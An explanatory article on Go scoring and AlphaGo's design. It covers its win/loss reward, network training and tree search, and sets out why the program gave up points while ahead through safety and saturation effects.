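# Why AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead

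## How Go is scored and what AlphaGo was

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built the program. Between October 2015 and May 2017, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, the South Korean master Lee Sedol and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often chose moves that lost points, and it won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

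### The board and the count

Go began in China more than 2,000 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and Black goes first. The standard grid has 19 lines each way, or 361 intersections. Stones never move once placed, and a block of connected stones leaves the board only when the opponent captures it by filling the last empty intersection next to it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, explains that a player may also pass or resign. The game ends with a count after consecutive passes, or without one if a player resigns.

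AlphaGo's matches used Chinese rules, which score by area. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty intersections those stones surround. Stones trapped in the opponent's area with no way to escape are removed before counting. Couëtoux and colleagues give an example on a 7×7 board in which Black has 21 points and White has 28. White also gets a bonus of 5.5 points for moving second, so White wins by 12.5.

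Japanese and Korean players use territory scoring instead: they count the empty points they surround and add the stones they have captured. The two methods nearly always agree on the winner, and the mathematics site NRICH shows why with a little algebra. Every stone played ends up either safe on the board or captured, so (leaving aside one rare kind of position)

area margin = territory margin + (stones Black played − stones White played).

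Because the players alternate, Black has normally played either the same number of stones as White or one more. In NRICH's 7×7 example, White wins by three points under area scoring and by four under territory scoring. The results differ by one point because Black played 20 stones and White played 19.

According to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, an unnecessary defensive move inside one's own territory loses a point under Japanese rules but not under Chinese rules, as long as the neutral points between the two sides are already filled. A spectator used to counting territory can therefore think AlphaGo has lost a point when its official score has not changed.

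### Komi and the two-point step

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives a fixed number of extra points called komi. Nobody knows exactly what number is fair. Japan raised komi from 4.5 to 5.5 and then, in 2002, to 6.5, because results kept favouring Black. For the match with Lee Sedol, the press release from Google DeepMind (2016) specified Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5.

The half point prevents draws. Each side's area is ordinarily a whole number, so the difference between them is too. Subtracting 7.5 from a whole number never leaves zero, so one side always wins by at least half a point.

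The margin also moves in steps of two, because when an intersection changes hands, one player loses a point and the other gains one. The whole board belongs to one player or the other, so if Black finishes with *B* points of area, White has 361 − *B*. Black's lead is 2*B* − 361 before komi, which is always odd, and 2*B* − 368.5 after komi.

| Black's area | White's area | Difference | Result with 7.5 komi |
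|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 175 | 11 | Black wins by 3.5 |
| 185 | 176 | 9 | Black wins by 1.5 |
| 184 | 177 | 7 | White wins by 0.5 |
| 183 | 178 | 5 | White wins by 2.5 |

Nothing lies between these rows. White can win by half a point, but Black's narrowest ordinary win is by one and a half.

Chinese officials write the same results differently. The 2002 Chinese rules, quoted in *硬核对比各国现代围棋规则的差异* (终军弱冠, 2025), start from half the board, 180.5, and have Black give back 3¾ stones, so Black needs more than 184.25 to win. Black wins by three quarters of a stone with 185 and loses by a quarter with 184. A "stone" in this notation is worth two points, so a quarter-stone win in a Chinese report is the same result as a half-point win in a Western one.

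The exception is a position called seki, in which opposing groups share empty points that neither side can safely fill. Chinese rules split those points equally. If their number is odd, each player gets an extra half point of area, the possible winning margins shift by one point, and Black with 184.5 wins by half a point. This rarely decides a game. According to the American Go E-Journal, such a seki coincides with a one-point result in fewer than one in a thousand games.

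The two-point step is also a handy check on old reports. Toby Manning refereed AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, and Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, gives White's winning margin in the first game as 1.5 points. The archive of game records *AlphaGo*, which the Dutch research institute CWI hosts, gives 2.5. With a komi of 7.5 and no odd seki, White cannot win by 1.5, so the archive is almost certainly right. (Manning did warn that the notes might contain errors.)

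### The endgame and slack moves

The endgame begins when both sides have staked out their main areas and only the borders are left to settle. There may be dozens of border moves, each worth a few points. A player values a move by comparing the score if Black plays there first with the score if White does.

When one side can capture two stones and the other can rescue them, the difference under territory scoring is four points, for the two prisoners and the two empty points where they stood. The blog series *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025) gets the same answer for area scoring by doubling the three intersections at stake and subtracting two. Doubling is needed because each intersection that changes hands shifts the margin by two points. Subtracting two accounts for the neutral point a player could have taken instead. By the same formula, a neutral point is worth 2 × 1 − 2 = 0,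 which is why players leave those points until last.

That formula holds for gote moves, which the opponent can ignore. A sente move makes a threat that the opponent has to answer, so the player takes the profit and also gets the next free turn. Playing the endgame well mostly means playing the sente moves in time and then taking the gote moves from largest to smallest. *Go endgame values with area counting* later adds that gote values are usually even and sente values usually odd.

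A human player normally takes all of these points, even with a comfortable lead, because the lead is only an estimate. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, recalled in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning AlphaGo's second game with Lee Sedol. If such strong players can misjudge the score, a player who believes the lead is three points has good reason to want five. The extra points also protect against later mistakes, and taking them usually has no downside because the player has to move somewhere anyway.

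A slack move gives up points that another available move would have kept, but it doesn't lose the game. More precisely, let *M* be the margin by which a player would win if both sides played perfectly from the current position, and let *m* be the margin perfect play would give after the move the player chose. The move is slack if *m* is smaller than *M* but above zero.

In 2017, AlphaGo gave up points while ahead in an exhibition game against five Chinese professionals playing as a team. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. AlphaGo's reply gave them much more, but its lead was so large that the lost points did not affect the result.

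A blunder turns a positive *M* into a negative *m*, so a won game becomes a lost one. Fan Hui made one in the third game of his match against AlphaGo. AlphaGo had given up a very large corner without getting enough in return, and Manning thought a quiet move would have secured the win for Fan. Instead, Fan overreached at move 65 and AlphaGo punished the mistake. Fan was so upset that he went out for a walk.

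A sacrifice can look worse than either and still lose nothing overall. The player gives up stones or area in one place and gets at least as much back somewhere else, so *m* equals *M*. Fan faced such a choice in the second game, when he could either live in a corner or abandon it for a stronger position in the centre.

Go has been solved exactly only on very small boards, so on a full board *M* and *m* are estimates until the last few moves. A move counts as slack regardless of why it was played, so a player far ahead who sensibly gives up two points to remove the last danger on the board has still played a slack move. Whether AlphaGo's slack moves made its lead any safer is a separate and harder question.

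The size of a loss can also depend on whether territory or area is counted. Suppose Black leads by nine points of territory before komi, and by nine points of area as well. Black then plays a move that loses one point of territory. The territory lead falls to eight, but the area lead stays at nine because Black gets the last neutral point when the territory lead is even. A second one-point loss reduces both leads to seven. So what a Japanese or Korean commentator calls a one-point loss reduces the official margin in an AlphaGo match by either zero or two points.

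### The program and its matches

AlphaGo was the first Go program to reach professional strength. As recently as 2000, the best programs could not beat strong young human players even with nine extra stones on the board at the start, the largest handicap in regular use. AlphaGo joined a search through possible continuations to two neural networks, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe: a policy network to select moves and a value network to predict the winner from a given position. It learned first from thousands of human games and then from games against itself, with winning as the goal, whatever the margin. DeepMind kept rebuilding it, so the name covers several programs of very different strength:

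- **October 2015:** AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0 in London. It ran on 176 graphics processors.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. It ran on 48 of Google's own machine-learning chips.
- **29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017:** AlphaGo Master played 60 fast games on two online servers, under the names Magist and Master, and won them all. Many of the opponents were among the best players in the world.
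- **May 2017:** AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.

In October 2017 DeepMind described another version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 and AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. The versions that played Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had ratings of roughly 3,100, 3,700 and 4,800 on DeepMind's Elo scale. A gap of 200 points on that scale means the stronger side wins about three games in four.

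Few of these games have a final score, because Go players consider it normal, even polite, to resign a hopeless position. Of the 13 games in the three formal matches, 11 ended by resignation, including one that AlphaGo resigned, its only loss to Lee. The other two, the first game against Fan Hui and the first against Ke Jie, went to a count. Of the 60 online games, 45 ended by resignation, one ended when the opponent ran out of time, and 14 reached a score. DeepMind also published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, all of which ended by resignation.

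The deficit at resignation varied widely. Fan was more than 20 points behind when he resigned the last game of his match. Lee was more than 10 points behind in his second game. In his fifth, he was only about 2.5 points behind, but no remaining move was worth more than half a point, so he could not catch up. These figures are observers' estimates because the games ended before they could be scored.

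The available scores come mostly from close games, because a player who is 20 points behind resigns, while one who is two points behind may well play to the end. The 14 online scores range from half a point to 7.5 points, and they would probably look similar even if AlphaGo had kept every point it could. They are also not strictly comparable with the match scores. Several of them, such as wins by 1.5 for White and 4.5 for Black, do not fit area scoring with a komi of 7.5, so the servers must have used a different komi or a different way of counting. We therefore cannot tell from a list of narrow wins whether AlphaGo let its leads shrink. We have to examine individual moves and what the program was computing when it chose them.

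## How AlphaGo was built to win by any margin

AlphaGo counted the score at the end of every training game and, during a match, at the end of thousands of fast simulated games before each move. Each time, it used the count to work out who had won and discarded the margin. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui in enough detail to find each place where this happened.

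### The reward

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that it will receive more in future. AlphaGo's reward was zero for every move until the game ended. The program then scored the final position and gave each player an outcome, *z*:

*z* = +1 for a win, *z* = −1 for a loss.

*z* records who won but not by how much. White gets +1 whether it wins by half a point or by 40.5 points. *z* has no value for a draw because komi rules out draws.

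Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, describes AlphaGo as having "a single reward at the end: win or lose". It earned nothing during the game for capturing stones or surrounding territory. Points mattered only if they changed the winner. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, observe that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program with the same kind of reward, also had no explicit incentive to win by more.

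### Training the policy network

DeepMind first trained the policy network, which proposes moves, to give a high probability to the move a strong human player had chosen. The training data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server. On positions it had not seen before, the network's first choice matched the human's 57% of the time.

This stage did not use the reward. The network probably learned some of the human habit of taking points even when ahead. This matters because the imitation network stayed in the finished program.

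DeepMind then made a copy and improved it through self-play. The current version of the copy played against earlier versions of itself, which DeepMind picked at random so that the network would not become good at beating only one opponent. It played 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all, in a day. After each batch, the training program replayed the games and changed the network's adjustable numbers, its weights *ρ*, according to this rule:

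Δ*ρ* ∝ *z* × ∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂*ρ*

Here *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network assigns to move *a* in position *s*. The derivative is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move more likely, and ∝ means "proportional to". *z* is +1 if the player went on to win, which makes the move more likely, and −1 if the player lost, which makes it less likely.

The rule is crude because it treats every move in a won game the same way, including the bad ones. It works only because good moves turn up more often in wins over a very large number of games. It also takes no account of the margin of victory, so a player's moves are multiplied by 1 whether the player won by 40.5 points or by half a point.

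DeepMind ran this stage twice, and the second time it replaced *z* with *z* − *v*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) is the value network's prediction of the outcome. When the player won, the multiplier was 0.1 if the prediction had been 0.9, and 1.5 if it had been −0.5. A surprising win therefore changed the weights more than an expected one, but a win by a large margin still counted no more than a narrow one. Subtracting the prediction made the network slightly stronger.

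Without any search, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

### Training the value network

The value network takes a position and returns one number between −1 and +1, which predicts the result if the self-play policy network played both sides from there to the end. Ideally, DeepMind would have predicted the result under perfect play, but, as Dean points out, there is no direct way to get data for that.

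When Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised the results. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome, so the network could recognise the game without learning to evaluate its positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

They therefore generated over 30 million new games and kept one position from each. For each game, the computer picked a random turn number between 1 and 450. The imitation network played both sides up to that turn, the computer made one completely random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. They recorded the position just after the random move, together with *z* for the player whose turn it was. With this data, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no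 longer memorising.

The final score of each game existed for a moment, when the computer counted the board, but only +1 or −1 went into the data. Training then adjusted the network to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the examples:

loss = (*z* − *v*)²

where *v* is the network's prediction. Suppose the self-play network wins nine out of ten games from some position. The average loss there is 0.9 × (1 − *v*)² + 0.1 × (−1 − *v*)², which is smallest when *v* = 0.8. If the nine wins were all by half a point, the best prediction is 0.8. If they were all by 40.5 points, the best prediction is still 0.8.

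More generally, if the player wins a fraction *p* of the games, the best prediction is *v* = 2*p* − 1. Turning this round gives

*p* = (1 + *v*) / 2,

so the value network's output is a win probability on a different scale. A *v* of 0 means an even game, and 0.8 means a 90% chance. Strictly speaking, it is the chance that one particular network would win against itself while playing without search. It is not the chance that AlphaGo would beat Fan Hui.

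To tell a half-point win from a 1.5-point loss, the network must compute something close to the score, so it probably contains some information about the score. But training did not reward it for estimating the score more accurately than it needed to predict the winner, and its only output was *v*.

The training games used a komi of 7.5, so the network learned to predict who wins with that komi. Its input described the stones, the empty points next to them, recent moves, possible captures and whose turn it was, but not komi, so its predictions could not adjust to a different value.

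In handicap games, White normally gives up komi. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo by having it give handicaps to other programs, they kept White's 7.5 points and gave Black the extra stones as well, because the value network predicted the winner under that komi. They also left out dynamic komi, a technique from earlier Go programs that adjusts an imaginary komi during play so that a lopsided game looks close.

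### How the search chose a move

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. Each branch is a legal move and leads to the position after that move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores

- *P*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the imitation network gives the move,
- *N*(*s*, *a*), the number of times the search has tried it, and
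- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value of the positions the search has reached through it.

The search then runs a great many simulations. Each one starts at the root and moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*). The second term is a bonus for exploration:

*u*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has tried any move from *s*, and *c* sets how much the program explores. In the match with Fan Hui, *c* was 5.

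Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 10,000 times, and the imitation network gives one of them a probability of 0.2. If the search has tried that move 99 times, its bonus is 5 × 0.2 × 100 / 100 = 1, which is large on a scale where *Q* runs from −1 to +1. If it has tried the move 1,999 times, the bonus is only 0.05. The search therefore begins with moves a strong human might play and gradually relies more on *Q*.

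The policy network that DeepMind had improved through self-play was stronger, but AlphaGo played better when *P* came from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues thought this was because humans consider a more varied set of good moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. So any human habit of taking points could influence which moves the search tried first, but it had no direct influence on how the search valued them.

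Each simulation moved through the tree until it reached a position at the edge, called a leaf. The program added a position to the tree once the search had tried the move leading to it more than about 40 times. AlphaGo evaluated the leaf in two ways. The value network gave its prediction, *v*. Then the program ran a playout, in which a much faster but weaker policy played both sides to the end of the game. This policy took two millionths of a second to choose a move, compared with three thousandths for the full policy network, and it matched human moves 24% of the time.

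At the end of the playout, the program counted the board. In the words of the paper, the outcome "is computed from the final score", and that outcome is again *z*, either +1 or −1. AlphaGo then mixed the two evaluations:

*V* = (1 − *λ*) × *v* + *λ* × *z*

The number *λ* (lambda) sets the weight of the playout. With *λ* = 0 the program uses only the value network, and with *λ* = 1 it uses only playouts. DeepMind used 0.5, and this version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

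Suppose AlphaGo is White and the value network gives a leaf 0.6. These are the evaluations for four possible playouts:

| Playout result | *z* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| White wins by 40.5 | +1 | 0.8 |
| White wins by 0.5 | +1 | 0.8 |
| White loses by 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| White loses by 41.5 | −1 | −0.2 |

The first two playouts have the same *V*, even though their scores are forty points apart. *V* drops by 1 between the middle two, which differ by only one intersection.

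The program then passes *V* back up the path it took through the tree. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and its *Q* becomes the average of all the evaluations made beneath it:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₙ) / *n*, where *n* = *N*(*s*, *a*).

The sign changes for the opponent's moves because the players' interests are opposed. The actual program kept separate running averages for the value network and the playouts, because their results arrived at different times, and combined the averages using the same *λ*.

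AlphaGo scores each playout as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the average doesn't reflect the margin. Suppose one move leads to ten playouts, of which White wins eight by half a point and loses two. Its average is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Another move also leads to ten playouts, of which White wins seven by 40.5 points and loses three. Its average is 0.4. If the value network and the bonus favor neither move, the search will spend more of its remaining time on the first.

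AlphaGo even used wins and losses to coordinate simulations running at the same time. While one simulation was following a path, the program temporarily recorded three extra losses for each move on it, so that the other simulations would try different paths. It removed those losses when the result came in.

When its time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. This was usually also the move with the highest average value, *Q*, because the search keeps returning to moves that do well. But the visit count is harder to distort, because a move tried only a few times can have a high average by luck. If the two measures disagreed, the match version searched for longer. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes the program as finding the move "most likely to lead it to win", which is a fair summary of the visit count's purpose.

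AlphaGo also used this scale to decide when to resign. It resigned when the best *Q* among its moves fell below −0.8, which the formula above converts to a 10% chance of winning, regardless of how many points it was behind. A certain loss by half a point would have a *Q* near −1, while *Q* might stay above the threshold with a much larger deficit in a complicated middle game.

### What later versions changed

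The version that beat Lee Sedol had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes this version as well as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that had two outputs, a list of move probabilities **p** and a prediction *v*. With no human games to imitate, it started from random weights. It played against itself, using the search to choose every move, and then adjusted its weights *θ* to reduce

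loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *k*‖*θ*‖²

None of the three terms includes the number of points. The first is the same as before, with *z* still +1 or −1. The second trains the network's move probabilities to match **π**, the probabilities that the search produced from its visit counts. The third is a small penalty on large weights, with *k* = 0.0001, to discourage memorising.

The search no longer used playouts. At a leaf, *V* was just *v*, and *Q* was the average of those predictions. In the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety. After that, and whenever it played at full strength, it chose the most visited move as before.

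Training without human games also removed the only way the program could have picked up a human preference for points. AlphaGo Zero learned only from the rules and the results of its own games. In one of those games, played after 70 hours of training, White won by half a point and received a result of +1, the same as for any other win.

DeepMind also used wins to choose between successive versions. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A network that won half its games by large margins and narrowly lost the other half would not have replaced it.

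AlphaGo Zero also continued to resign based on the predicted result. To save time, it resigned training games that were clearly lost. The training program set the resignation threshold automatically so that AlphaGo Zero could have won fewer than 5% of the resigned games, and checked this by having it play a tenth of all games to the end. A resigned game still has a winner, which was all the training needed. If the target had been the margin, every resigned game would have needed an estimate of its final score.

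Training used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a strict form of area counting that gives a definite answer even when the players stop before settling their borders.

AlphaGo Master, which played the half-point game against Ke Jie, came between these designs. According to Silver and colleagues, it had the same kind of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the playouts and some hand-designed inputs, and its training began with human games. Andy Okun, who reported from the match in Wuzhen, however, heard Silver, the project's lead researcher, say in a talk that Master had learned entirely from games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves. The paper is probably more reliable, because it is later and more detailed. If it is right, some human habits may have survived in Master's choice of moves to consider. In both accounts, Master was still trained to predict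 wins and losses.

When DeepMind extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo Zero "estimates and optimises the probability of winning". They also suggested that having only two possible outcomes may make Go easier for a neural network to learn. (Earlier Go programs that averaged points had generally played worse than those that counted wins.) Chess games can also end in a draw, which their new program, AlphaZero, scored as 0. In Go, it still learned from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

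## Why a program that is ahead gives up points

An objective that ignores the margin treats small and large wins alike, so it does not by itself make a program give up points. AlphaGo's lead could still shrink for two reasons. The first is safety, where the search chooses a move that gives up points because it makes the win more likely. The second is saturation, where the win is already so nearly certain that good and bad moves receive almost the same estimate, and something other than the objective decides between them. Many explanations of AlphaGo's slack moves do not distinguish safety from saturation, although they explain different moves.

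### From the lead to the chance of winning

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, describe a curve that makes the difference easy to see. Their Go program, SAI, estimates two numbers for each position. One is the expected lead in points. The other, *β* (beta), measures how settled the game is, or how far the program can rely on that lead whatever moves follow. If the lead already includes komi, the chance of winning is

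*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × lead))

A lead of zero gives 50%. As the lead grows, *p* rises steeply at first and then flattens just below 100%. It flattens sooner when *β* is larger. *β* is low early in a game, when one fight can wipe out a ten-point lead, and high near the end, when few of the remaining moves can change the score. On a 7×7 board, SAI's *β* was above 5 in finished and nearly finished positions, and its estimate of the score was usually within half a point of the true score.

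AlphaGo did not calculate *β* or a lead. The numbers below illustrate how any accurate estimate of winning chances would behave, and were not measured from AlphaGo. The leads are averages over possible results, so they don't have to change in two-point steps as final scores do.

### Paying points for safety

Suppose a program leads by 12 points in the middle game, but one of its large groups could still die, so *β* is only 0.25. Its chance of winning is 95.3%. If it uses a move to make the group safe, the opponent takes seven points elsewhere and the lead shrinks to five. But the last dangerous fight is now settled, so *β* rises to 1 and the chance of winning rises to 99.3%. Giving up the seven points is right because it cuts the risk of losing from nearly one in 20 to less than one in 100.

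Because *p* depends only on *β* multiplied by the lead, we can calculate how many points the program can give up for safety without lowering its chance of winning. Before the move, the product was 12 × 0.25 = 3. At *β* = 1, any lead of more than three points is an improvement, so the program could have given up almost nine points. If the move had raised *β* only to 0.5, giving up seven points would have been a mistake, because the remaining five-point lead would have given a 92.4% chance of winning, lower than before the move.

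Good human players make this trade too. The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp worked out a cautious strategy called sentestrat, in which a player answers every threat that is bigger than anything else on the board. This limits what the opponent can gain but lets the opponent choose where to play. Spight and Novack discuss the strategy with other Go players in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, and Spight thought it worth considering for a player who is far enough ahead.

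Irpan (2016), who had used Monte Carlo tree search in his own research, applied the same idea to AlphaGo during its match with Lee Sedol. In the second game, commentators had criticised moves that gave up points for nothing. Irpan considered two explanations for such a move: the search had overlooked the harm, or the move raised the chance of winning, perhaps by forcing a series of replies that left less uncertainty. He called the second "consolidation" and recommended assuming it whenever the program went on to win, especially if the move came in the endgame.

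Some of AlphaGo's moves look like consolidation. Fan Hui later wrote commentaries for DeepMind that included AlphaGo's own estimates. His *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo's win probability in the fifth game against Lee as 84% at move 90. Lee then moved to reduce AlphaGo's area in the centre. AlphaGo made some exchanges at the bottom instead of defending the area, and played a solid jump at move 100. By move 106 its estimate was 86%. The jump may have helped, but according to AlphaGo's analysis Lee's next few moves were also flawed, so the small rise is only weak evidence that it did.

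Irpan gives two explanations but leaves out a third, in which the move makes the win no safer and the lost points barely change the search's estimate of the chance of winning.

### When almost every move wins

Suppose the program now leads by 20.5 points with *β* at 0.6. One move keeps the whole lead. Another reduces it to 15.5 points and leaves *β* unchanged. The second move reduces the chance of winning by only about 0.009 percentage points. In a level game with the same *β*, losing five points would reduce it by about 45 percentage points.

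| Illustration | *β* | Lead | Win probability | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing a weak group | 0.25, then 1 | 12 → 5 | 95.3% → 99.3% | +4 |
| Far ahead | 0.6 | 20.5 → 15.5 | 99.9995% → 99.9909% | −0.009 |
| Level | 0.6 | 0 → −5 | 50% → 4.7% | −45 |
| Last moves, small lead | 20 | 2.5 → 0.5 | almost 100% → 99.995% | −0.005 |
| Last moves, smallest lead | 20 | 0.5 → −1.5 | 99.995% → almost 0% | −100 |

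A difference of 0.009 percentage points is hard for a program to detect from playouts. If it runs 10,000 playouts after each move, it will see about one loss on average after the worse move and almost always none after the better one. The standard error (the typical random error in an estimate) is about 0.01 percentage points for the worse move, roughly as large as the difference. In 38% of such comparisons, both moves would win all 10,000 playouts. Telling them apart reliably would take about 50,000 playouts for each move, whereas half a dozen would usually be enough in the level game.

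The value network does not solve the problem. The two positions differ by only 0.00017 on its scale from −1 to +1. AlphaGo's training minimised the squared error, so giving both positions the same value would increase the network's average loss on them by at most 0.00000003. Training would hardly correct an error that small.

The policy network then largely determines the choice. As the search formula in the previous section shows, when two moves have the same average value, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to their policy network probabilities. If the network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.3, and the search visits them 10,000 times in total, they will receive about 6,250 and 3,750 visits. Each move then has an exploration bonus of 0.04, more than 200 times the difference in value. The search will therefore play the move with the higher policy probability,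 even if the other is worth five more points.

In the versions that played Fan and Lee, the network trained to imitate human players would often have steered AlphaGo towards the ordinary endgame move. AlphaGo Zero was not trained on human games. In saturated positions, where the estimated chance of winning was about the same for many moves, the visit counts it learned from would largely have reflected the probabilities its network already gave those moves. AlphaGo Zero could therefore have kept playing slack moves throughout training without losing any games because of them.

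Morandin and colleagues compare saturation to the "vanishing gradient" problem in neural networks, where learning stalls because the curve it follows has become almost flat. In the example above, an extra point at a lead of 15.5 points adds about 1/2,700 as much to the chance of winning as it does in a level game.

Bias is probably a bigger problem than random error for a program as fast as AlphaGo. With a million playouts for each move, a difference of 0.009 percentage points would be about nine standard errors. In the discussion with Spight and Novack, a contributor called lightvector argued that bias matters far more at that scale. Playouts resemble very fast games between weak and careless players. If these players' typical blunders spoil the better move slightly more often, running more playouts reduces the random error but still leaves the worse move with the higher estimate.

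### Baudiš's diagnosis

Go programmers knew about this problem before AlphaGo. Petr Baudiš, who wrote the open-source program Pachi, noticed that programs using Monte Carlo tree search chose strange moves when they were far ahead or far behind. He attributed this to a "low signal-to-noise ratio" (Baudiš, 2011). The signal is the amount by which a better move raises the win rate, and the noise is the variation in the playouts. Althöfer (2012) called this a concise description of the basic problem.

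*MCTS with Information Sharing*, a thesis by Baudiš (2011), gives a longer explanation. When a program has almost won, most playouts end in a win whatever it plays, because random play rarely overturns a large lead. A move that secures more points therefore scores only slightly better than a move with no effect.

Baudiš found the problem most troublesome in handicap games, where a head start of several stones can bring the chance of winning close to 100% even while *β* is low. At the match in Wuzhen, David Silver said that AlphaGo Master was three handicap stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, but that this might not convert directly into a handicap against humans. Okun reported that professionals at the match thought AlphaGo might have a similar problem in handicap games, and that if it were given three stones, it might play slowly and let its opponent catch up.

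According to Baudiš, a strong human with a large lead first defends any remaining weaknesses and avoids complicated fights, then tries to extend the lead. A Monte Carlo program does little to protect its stones and may carelessly enter a dangerous sequence. This is almost the opposite of the consolidation Irpan describes. If the program's estimates are too noisy to show which points matter, the same noise may also hide serious risks.

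The diagnosis has experimental support, because Pachi won more games after Baudiš gave it dynamic komi, which made its calculations treat lopsided positions as close. But Pachi had no neural networks, and its simple playouts were probably much less accurate than AlphaGo's combined estimates. AlphaGo could therefore have the same problem but make fewer dangerous mistakes because of it.

### Which explanation fits which moves

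After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point, Hassabis explained that DeepMind had built it to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin (Engadget, *Google’s AlphaGo AI defeats the world’s best human Go player*). That is accurate and compatible with both the safety and saturation explanations. People often read it as the stronger claim that AlphaGo gives up points because doing so is the surest way to win. If that claim is right, its slack moves should make the win safer.

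Many of them apparently do not. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9-dan, reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself in a long video series. Viewers attribute to him the observation that the winning side often wastes points late in the endgame. It may lead by a point or two with 20 moves left and finish ahead by only half a point, without ever letting the lead disappear. These late moves do not seem to remove any risk. By 2020 Redmond treated the pattern as a matter of course. Previewing one game in which two large groups had nearly died, he said it would end with "a half point difference of course", as American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020) quotes him. (Such margins come from commentators' counts, because the published self-play games ended by resignation.)

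The last two rows of the table show how saturation can produce this pattern. With only a few predictable moves left, *β* is very high, and a White lead of 2.5 points is hardly safer than a lead of half a point. Giving up two more points after that would lose the game, and the search can easily detect this because so few moves remain. The lead can therefore fall to half a point and stop there.

Move 264 of the fifth game against Lee is a smaller example. AlphaGo could choose between two moves that would each prevent the opponent from making a profitable threat. By Spight's count, it took the one worth 1 point and left the one worth 1.25, though the smaller move was not obviously safer. Spight called this only a misstep, since it did not affect the result and may not even have changed the final score, but he pointed out that the same choice could lose a different game.

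Safety is therefore a better explanation in the middle game, while groups can still die and a single move can raise *β* substantially. Once every group is safe and only the borders remain to be settled, moves can add little safety, and saturation explains more. Saturation can come earlier when the lead is large and later when it is very small. At move 144 of the fifth game, AlphaGo's estimate was 92%, although Fan describes the gap as small. If the lead was about 2.5 points, as observers estimated at the end, *β* was about 1. Losing two points would have cut AlphaGo's chance of winning to about 62%, so it still had a strong reason to keep them.

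Some lost points fit neither explanation. In one of AlphaGo's games against itself, White gave up territory with move 126. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan suggests that AlphaGo might favor clear positions but says the move has to count as a mistake. Black's win probability was 56% after move 106 and 53% after move 133. White was therefore slightly behind, with no lead to protect, and the win probability was far from saturated.

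Redmond found a more dramatic case in the tenth self-play game (American Go E-Journal, *Redmond Reviews*, 2017). At move 113 White was ahead and a quiet endgame seemed likely. By move 121 White had given away about 20 points in a trade. A fight in the centre soon put ten groups in danger, although a program giving up points for safety should have made the board calmer.

White's lead may never have been as large as it looked, though. Earlier in the game with the mistaken move 126, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two of China's strongest professionals, called the position completely one-sided in White's favour, but AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 51.5%. Human estimates of who is ahead in the middle game are a poor basis for deciding that a move wasted a won position. AlphaGo's estimates from before and after White's trade in the tenth game would be more useful.

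### When the estimate is wrong

Slack moves do no harm when the program really is winning, but the points they give up can decide the game if it has misjudged part of the board. According to lightvector, strong programs of the previous generation lost some games this way. A program such as Zen would count a group as safe when it was not and give up points elsewhere because it seemed far ahead. Its remaining lead was then too small to make up for the mistake.

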